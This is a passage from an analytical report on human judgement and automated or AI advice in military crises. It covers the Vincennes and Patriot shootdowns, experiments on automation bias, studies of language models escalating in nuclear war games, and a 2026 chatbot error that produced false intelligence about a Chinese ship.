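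But Nazir and Imtiaz also write that Petrov overrode his console because he understood how Oko worked and knew that it could fail. This suggests instead that the joint system of officer and software worked because one person knew the software unusually well. Blair thought that Petrov, unlike officers trained to tick boxes, did not treat the computer's assessment as final. Unal and colleagues suspect that someone without Petrov's scientific background would have examined the data less critically.

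The two readings lead to different advice. If ordinary human judgement was enough, a government could put any sensible officer at the console. If Petrov's knowledge of Oko made the difference, the officer would also need to know how the software fails, and its designers would have to make it understandable to an officer.

Petrov's own explanations suggest that both his technical knowledge and his general military training mattered. His doubts about the rating of 3 depended on technical knowledge that most duty officers probably lacked. But any Soviet officer would have learned to expect a massive attack, and so could have reasoned that five missiles were too few. Knowing about Oko's faults probably made it easier for Petrov to trust that reasoning when the computer contradicted it, but nobody can say whether he would have decided differently without that knowledge. Soviet trainers could have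 investigated this by showing the same five launches to other duty officers in a drill, but no results from such a test are public.

### Why one success cannot give a success rate

Even if Petrov's judgement was excellent, it was one decision by one officer. Suppose only one officer in ten would have called the alarm false. The chance that such an officer was on duty that night would still have been one in ten, which is too high to rule out. Petrov was there only because a colleague was ill. If he really thought the odds were even, he could easily have decided the other way.

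The story also became famous because it ended well. If another officer had wrongly confirmed a false alarm and the General Staff had then rejected it, the Soviet government would have had good reason to keep the error secret, as it did with Petrov's case for years. Historians' counts of such failures may therefore be too low.

Officers also correctly dismissed the false NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, but their task was easier than Petrov's. Their satellites were working properly and showed no attack, contrary to the computer warnings, whereas Petrov's satellites had produced the false data. None of these cases shows how often an officer would dismiss a real attack.

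## Shootdowns by the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems

Mistaken shootdowns by the crews of two American air-defence systems left much better evidence than Petrov's memories. In 1988, the crew of a Navy warship mistook an airliner for a fighter, while the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner's flight. In 2003, the Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, misidentified friendly jets as enemy missiles, and several inquiries established why.

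### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the radar data and most operators' button presses, but not what the captain, Will Rogers, and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so nobody knows which data they called up.

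The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and there were intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. Rogers pursued the gunboats and was in a gun battle with them when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai.

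| Minutes after detection | Aegis data (distance in nautical miles) | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 feet, 47 miles away | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", the standing rule for flights from Iran |
| 2 | 4,000 feet, 40 miles | Began radio warnings |
| 3 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 4 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | Rogers told his superior he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
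| 5 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft |
| 6 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, 16 to 14 miles | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | 12,400 to 13,500 feet, 12 to 8 miles | Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the aircraft |

The F-14 report came from a confusion over identification codes. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent only a civilian one. But one operator's console briefly showed a military code that Iranian F-14s used. After the operator selected the airliner, its symbol moved across the screen, but the console kept querying the area over Bandar Abbas. The query area had to be moved by hand, and the operator did not move it for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the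 ground, because the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

A sailor also looked for the flight in the airline timetable and did not find it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. Within about a minute the label "F-14" was on one of the large screens at the front of the room.

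The reports of a descending aircraft are harder to explain. Flight 655 climbed continuously, and the ship's crew correctly gave its altitude in their radio warnings as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. Yet 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer who passed on track data began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Three others on watch thought so too, perhaps only because they had heard the petty officer.

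The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller displays. Rogers did not normally use his smaller display. His air-warfare adviser had one in front of him but did not check it, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer's error was due to scenario fulfilment. On this view, the petty officer was so sure an F-14 was attacking that they unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have read out the shrinking distance, which listeners mistook for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the display. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

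A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes's computer first assigned the airliner the number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131, and the linked computers adopted that number. Three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes reported later that day that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner had never gone much above 385 before the missiles hit. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having shared the number 4131, but this does not exclude a mix-up over the old number. The similar speeds could also be a coincidence, since the airliner may have gone faster as it fell.

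Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation because the errors that mattered most made the aircraft look more dangerous than it was, whereas random misreadings would sometimes have made it look less dangerous. But the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and they could have used scenario fulfilment to explain almost any misreading.

### Criticism of the captain and the inquiry

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given, and that nobody in the Navy was culpable. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe added that without the F-14 label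 the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe meant this to defend Rogers, but it is also a serious criticism of the rules. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area. Under these rules, an airliner from Iran had to prove it was harmless by answering warnings on a channel its pilots were probably too busy to monitor.

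Critics of Rogers have focused on what he did before the airliner took off. Fogarty recorded in a single line that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle, while its crew was telling the aircraft by radio that the ship was in international waters. John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy of a cover-up in "Sea of Lies", a 1992 *Newsweek* article. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, publicly criticised the Vincennes for being too aggressive. If they are right, Rogers helped create the time pressure that Fogarty treated as an excuse. Fogarty was not fully independent, since he worked for Central Command, which was responsible for the operation.

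Rogers had also seated his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him and added radio duties to that officer's job, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of the air-defence consoles. Crist thought this change removed a check on the information reaching the captain. One officer did stand up and call out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, but nobody seems to have followed it up.

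Carlson's ship, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and he decided that it was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was not using radar, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. Two of his crew identified it as an airliner carrying pilgrims, although the officer they reported to did not remember hearing this. But Carlson's calmer judgement doesn't prove that he would have done better in Rogers's place, because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards him.

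### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets in eleven days. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Patriot software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that they fitted a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder was not answering, probably because its power supply had failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that could have served as a backup, and its communications equipment was still on the way from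 the United States.

The operators saw a missile symbol coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised by the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that after the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a chance to check before a missile left the launcher, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as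 soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own sensor, found a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The official summary differs from Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found two Patriot units had mistaken the jet for a missile and soldiers had broken launch procedures. An Army board wanted to reprimand the battalion officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If he is right that the track was false from the start, nobody could have recognised White's jet by studying the track more carefully.

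Operators can in principle override Patriot. In semi-automatic mode it fires only with their approval, and in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it. Hawley complains that in automatic mode they have few chances to influence its decisions before it fires. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-total automation suited Safeguard, because in a nuclear war people would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where it could easily confuse missiles with ordinary aircraft.

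The Army originally told Patriot crews not to use the system's automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle every step. Radars and jamming equipment on friendly aircraft soon produced false targets. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriot units then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

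The Army did not build on that experience. Hawley writes that it came home overconfident, trained operators less and staffed crews with less experienced people. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that in the months before the 2003 invasion, friendly aircraft again appeared as missiles on the screens of a Patriot unit in Jordan, but that nobody warned other crews.

### How much can operators supervise?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even an error rate of one in a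 million would have produced a few false threats.

The Board found that the transponder system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. It also found that air-defence units shared too little information, and that the Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley agreed but thought that more control would not be enough. An Army general had asked him how to keep crews alert through a day of boredom that might end in a minute of panic. Hawley answered, much as Bainbridge did, that people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and at taking over from it suddenly. He concluded that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", even with a person at the console. By 2017 he was no longer sure what training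 would be adequate for the job.

Hawley's view is more credible because he had warned about the automatic mode in a paper written in 1992. One of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Critics of the component view need predictions like this. However, the paper was not published until 2005, and Hawley admits that researchers like him can predict what kinds of error will happen but not when or how often.

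### Misreading good data and trusting bad data

Automation bias fits the Patriot crews much better than the Vincennes crew. The Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew trusted each other's mistaken reports over displays that were correct.

It is hard to draw a simple rule about trusting the computer from the two cases. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. But in 2003, training Patriot crews to rely on the computer contributed to the deaths of three airmen. Crews need to know which outputs are reliable and under what conditions, as Petrov did when he doubted his computer's confidence rating.

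People and equipment contributed to both errors, so the contrast is not perfect. The Vincennes's false F-14 code came from a console that allowed the symbol and the query area to separate. Crowe was right that Aegis had worked as designed, but its designers had left altitude off the screens the captain was watching. In the F/A-18 case, the software reported a missile that did not exist, but the interceptor would not have launched without an ambiguous order.

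*Machine Failing* (2024) uses both cases to argue that such accidents begin much earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon does most of its realistic testing when a system is nearly finished and there is rarely money or time to redesign it. This could explain the Tornado criteria and the missing altitude display, but not why the Army cut training after 1991 or why Rogers put an inexperienced officer at the air-defence consoles.

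### What changed, and whether it helped

The table combines the official recommendations with the changes that Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* and in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

| Area | Aegis and the Gulf, after 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Displays and controls | Investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens, with a sign for climbing or descending, and making the query area follow the selected aircraft | A "Weapon Safe" setting made operators approve each shot; British commanders recommended a cockpit warning for every transponder fault |
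| Training | Fogarty proposed exercises in which drones imitate airliners among hostile targets | Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the software's classifications |
| Procedure | Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled every flight from Iran "assumed enemy" | The Air Force took over the authority to fire; British commanders recommended testing every transponder after take-off |

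There is little public evidence on how well the Aegis changes worked. The inquiry ended with recommendations, and shootdowns of airliners are so rare that years without another one are only weak evidence that the changes helped.

The Patriot record is somewhat better documented and not very encouraging. After the Air Force took control, no Patriot unit fired again during the invasion, but no more Iraqi missiles arrived either, so nobody learned whether the new arrangement would have stopped one. Hawley and the Army's air-defence school tried more demanding practice under expert instructors, with good results. The Army bought more training equipment but largely ignored the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews were still making errors like those of 2003 in tests of new software,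 especially when events did not follow the script.

### What carries over to nuclear warning

Rogers made his decision about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of a threat, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A president deciding on launch under attack might have around seven minutes, but would probably know much less about the equipment than they did. Like Rogers, the president would depend on spoken summaries. On the Vincennes, a false report went from a petty officer to Rogers in seconds, and nobody compared it with the number on the display. A false report could also go unchecked in a hurried telephone conference.

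The false alarm aboard the Vincennes came during real fighting, unlike the NORAD alarms and Petrov's. The gun battle gave the crew good reason to worry more about an unknown aircraft, but it also distracted the captain and made weak evidence look convincing. Officers judging a missile warning during a war between nuclear powers would face both problems.

The crew of the Vincennes also resembled nuclear warning crews in their lack of experience. The ship had never been in combat before that morning, and nuclear warning crews get plenty of practice with harmless launches but none with a real attack.

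The largest difference between these shootdowns and nuclear warning is who can fire. Rogers and the Patriot crews could fire on their own authority, at least in self-defence, but no American warning officer can launch a nuclear missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had little information from outside its own unit, whereas several command posts compare nuclear warnings with data from different kinds of sensors.

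Adding people to a decision does not always make it safer. Rogers asked his superior for permission to fire and received it, on condition that he warn the aircraft first. The superior had no live data of his own, so he could not check whether the aircraft was an F-14. A president who hears only one summary of the sensor data would be in much the same position.

The risks of waiting also differ for a ship's captain and a president. Rogers believed that his missiles would be less effective once the aircraft came within ten miles, and that he could lose his ship if he waited for proof. A president who waited could still retaliate with submarines.

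## Experiments on AI advice in simulated crises

Experimenters can test how a computer's advice affects decisions by giving it to some participants and not others, or by making it wrong on purpose. The inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns could not establish what the same crews would have done with different advice. However, participants in experiments know that nobody will die, so they may not decide as they would in a real crisis.

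### Who follows a computer's advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice, except in some rounds, and could change their answer. The experimenters told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

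Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other characteristics held constant, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI have heard what it can do but not how it fails.

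Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 correct answers in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source. The results therefore show how much people relied on the AI, but not how often they relied on it too much. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is also little data for the top of the scale.

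Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring mistakes. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

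The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they could not assign people to West Point at random. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and all were training for the American army, while the public came from nine countries.

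Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably far too high. The number of rounds they analysed matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct. The 45% therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

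The 8% and 18% figures can serve as rough estimates of how often the officer defers to the machine in the earlier calculation of how many false alarms get past both. If the officer deferred 8% of the time, about two and a half times as many false alarms would get through as with independent judgement. At 18%, more than four times as many would get through, which is still far fewer than when the officer usually defers.

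Real warning crews might defer to AI more than the participants in these experiments did. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more willing to defend their answers, whereas a warning officer usually sees the machine's alert first. The experiments also didn't test one of the two forms of automation bias, missing a threat because the AI failed to flag it, since every round began with an aircraft on the screen.

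Horowitz and Kahn chose this task partly because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. Their results are therefore more relevant to warning crews than to a president, who has to weigh an adversary's intentions and cannot check the answer against a picture.

### One crisis, played three times

The European Leadership Network, a think tank whose members include past and present European leaders, held a workshop on these higher-level decisions. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, February 2026) reports the results. The participants came from the network's group for younger professionals and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. In groups, they played the same nuclear crisis three times on a prototype simulator.

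In the first round, the groups had only intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussions. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. These disruptions continued in the third round, and the simulator also warned the groups at points where bias might affect their thinking. The warnings did not recommend any decision.

Participants described trusting the AI selectively. When its output matched what a group already believed, the group treated it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the output contradicted the group, they tended to set it aside, and few groups described asking what the software's assumptions were. Participants thought that people who were unsure of themselves might instead rely on the system too much.

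Selective trust could make the same person show automation bias in one meeting and algorithm aversion in the next. It also removes most of the benefit of good advice. Suppose a leader judges correctly whether an adversary is preparing to attack 80% of the time, and an AI system does so 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, these invented numbers give four possible results:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
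|---|---|---|
| Leader is right | 72% | 8% |
| Leader is wrong | 18% | 2% |

A leader who accepts the AI's answer only when it agrees with their own is still right 80% of the time, the same as without the AI. When the two agree, in 74% of cases, the leader can reasonably feel more confident, because the shared answer is right about 97% of the time. But when they disagree, the leader keeps an answer that has only a 31% chance of being right. If the leader and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same intelligence reports, their shared answer is right less than 97% of the time.

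The participants' starting assumptions may matter as much as the software. Before the simulation, many expected any conciliatory signal from an adversary to be a trick, and they tended to see their own side's nuclear posture as defensive. If a group like this trusted AI selectively, its members would accept an AI warning of attack more readily than an AI assessment that a peace offer was sincere.

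The workshop is weak evidence that any of this happens in a real crisis. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so a change in the third round could have come from the warnings or from having played the crisis twice before. Pogrebna and Paul had also asked participants to look for bias, which made them more likely to report it. The findings are participants' reflections, often about what leaders might do, with no count of how often groups accepted or rejected the AI's output. To test selective trust, researchers could record each group's opinion, then randomly give the group AI output that agreed or disagreed with that opinion. They could test the warnings by giving them to some groups in the first round.

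### Experts and language models in the same war game

Much of the recent research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), put such models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

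In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the teams' decisions. The game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the models' choices changed with details of the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. The simulated players also disagreed very little in the discussions the models wrote for them.

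These are useful warnings for anyone who wants to use a language model to play an adversary in a war game. If the model makes much the same decisions for a pacifist and an aggressor, it won't help a president understand a particular foreign leader. But the experts and the models played separately, so the study does not show what the experts would have done with a model's advice.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

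In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side could see the other's choice in advance. To imitate accidents and misunderstandings, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

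At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four of its games against the other models, but with a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and be dangerous in another. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in behavior. If the conclusion is right, developers who tested advisory software only in slow-moving crises could miss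 how it would behave in a launch under attack.

The game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. The instructions also described one leader as highly tolerant of risk and, in some scenarios, included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison, and a person trying to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons, so the results do not show that language models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war.

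Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much simpler game to test nine models. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

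Five of the models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language, but the advice of others varied with the language. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, it recommended one in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which dwells more on their victims, may have influenced the model, but could not check this without access to its training data.

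Touchent also tested an even smaller change. Adding an instruction to write out all the analysis in English raised the rate of recommended strikes in the easy-victory scenario from 40% to 93%. With the same English instructions and a request to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%, though none of these changes altered the military situation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios more realistic than a game in which a nuclear strike carries no risk. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the researchers varied which real country had to make the decision. They asked eight models every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

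In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account.

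The models were often inconsistent, giving the same answer to an escalation question all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, and experts might disagree with each other just as much.

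GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation, in English | 100% of runs |

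These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question gives it only one. Even so, the same model went from almost never choosing nuclear use to always choosing it. This is a problem for the component view, which depends on the machine having a reasonably stable error rate. To estimate that rate, an official would have to test the model with the same instructions, deadlines and kinds of question as in actual use.

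### Can generated scenarios change what leaders imagine?

Some scholars of nuclear strategy worry more about the futures that AI leads people to imagine than about bad recommendations. They distinguish forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores many possible futures so that planners are less surprised by whichever one happens. An AI tool that generates text or images can combine the two by producing a vivid story about an adversary's next moves and attaching a probability to it. A reader may then mistake one imagined future for a prediction.

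On this argument, planners who read many scenarios that end in nuclear war may come to see it as a normal outcome. Officers may also read hostile intent into ambiguous movements because a simulated adversary made the same movements before attacking. If one government prepares for an attack in a scenario its software generated, another may notice and prepare too, which would make the scenario look accurate. The KGB's RYaN reports fed Soviet fears in a similar way without generative AI.

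Psychologists have good evidence that added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. A tool that can write hundreds of detailed scenarios could have the same effect, though this experiment did not involve AI or people making decisions in a crisis.

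Researchers have also tested the software's output. Jensen and colleagues found that models suggest nuclear threats fairly often, and Touchent found that their advice can depend on irrelevant wording. Neither study measured whether reading the output changed anyone's mind. The workshop participants' accounts of selective trust are only anecdotal, but they are more relevant to that question, because a frightened group might accept a frightening scenario without questioning it.

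No experiment described here has tested the later steps, such as whether AI-written scenarios make leaders think an attack is more likely, or whether leaders with such tools consider fewer peaceful options. None had two human teams use AI against each other, which would be the obvious way to look for a spiral of mutual fear. Payne's models often escalated against each other, but his game had no human players and rewarded the models for escalating.

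### Could the same tools widen the options?

The opposite result is also possible. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study diplomacy and trust between leaders, argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand a crisis from the adversary's side. Participants in the European workshop also thought that a well-designed tool could expose hidden assumptions, suggest alternatives and show how uncertain an estimate was. A language model could also list possible explanations for an adversary's behaviour in seconds, including some that a junior analyst might be afraid to raise.

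Jensen and colleagues provide a little evidence for this. They repeated some of their questions with an extra choice, "None of the above", which let a model propose its own answer. The models took that choice in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, an option missing from the original list. Only one of the 40 alternatives proposed across all subjects involved nuclear weapons. However, most of the proposals combined or qualified options already on the list, so the models added useful detail more often than new ideas.

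Inconsistency could be useful if people expected it. A planner who ran the same question twenty times and read all the answers might find options that a single run would miss. But a planner who asked once and assumed the model would always give the same answer could be badly misled.

Extra options also take time to consider. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Such a delay could prevent a serious mistake in a crisis that lasts for days, but it could use up most of the time the president has to decide on a launch under attack.

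How a tool presents its output may determine which effect is stronger. Showing one scenario with a precise probability encourages the reader to accept it. A tool might weaken selective trust by having readers state their beliefs first, then showing them the best case against those beliefs. The third round of the European workshop moved towards this design, but because the rounds ran in a fixed order, it is impossible to tell whether the warnings helped.

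### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned senior decision-makers to work with or without AI advice, and no such experiment seems to have been published. Members of the public and cadets followed or rejected AI advice under controlled conditions, but their task was to identify aircraft. Lamparth's experts played a crisis without AI advice, and most of the nuclear simulations had no human decision-makers. Real incidents, such as a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026, can show that something went wrong, but not how often AI advice makes decisions better or worse.

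A good experiment would recruit people who have advised presidents and prime ministers, or commanded nuclear forces, and put them through the same simulated crises. Some would get no advice, some would get advice from an AI system, and some would get the same advice from a human analyst, to check whether any effect came from the AI or from having a second opinion. The researchers would make some of the advice wrong. They would also include both real attacks and false alarms, because otherwise a tool that called every warning false could appear to improve people's judgment.

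The researchers should record more than the final decision. They could ask each participant to estimate the chance of an attack and list the options worth considering, both before and after the advice. This would test selective trust as well as the competing claims about imagination. The critics would have a strong case if AI scenarios made participants think an attack was more likely when the evidence had not changed. If participants instead listed more options and recognised more false alarms without missing more real attacks, that would strongly support the optimists.

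Researchers would need about 175 people in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 18% and 8% in the West Point study. Few countries have that many people with suitable experience. Fewer would be enough if each person faced several crises, but participants might then learn to expect planted errors. Governments could do this more easily than universities because their officials already take part in crisis exercises, where the AI tool could be switched on or off at random.

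## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials found that an analyst had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

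As far as anyone has reported, nuclear command was not involved. But unlike the participants in the experiments, the people who received the chatbot's answer believed it was real intelligence, and they began to act on it.

### What CNN's sources described

The account rests on four anonymous sources. In the passages of the story that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, all four said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

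The analyst worked for a special operations command. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst also relied on AI when writing up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports.

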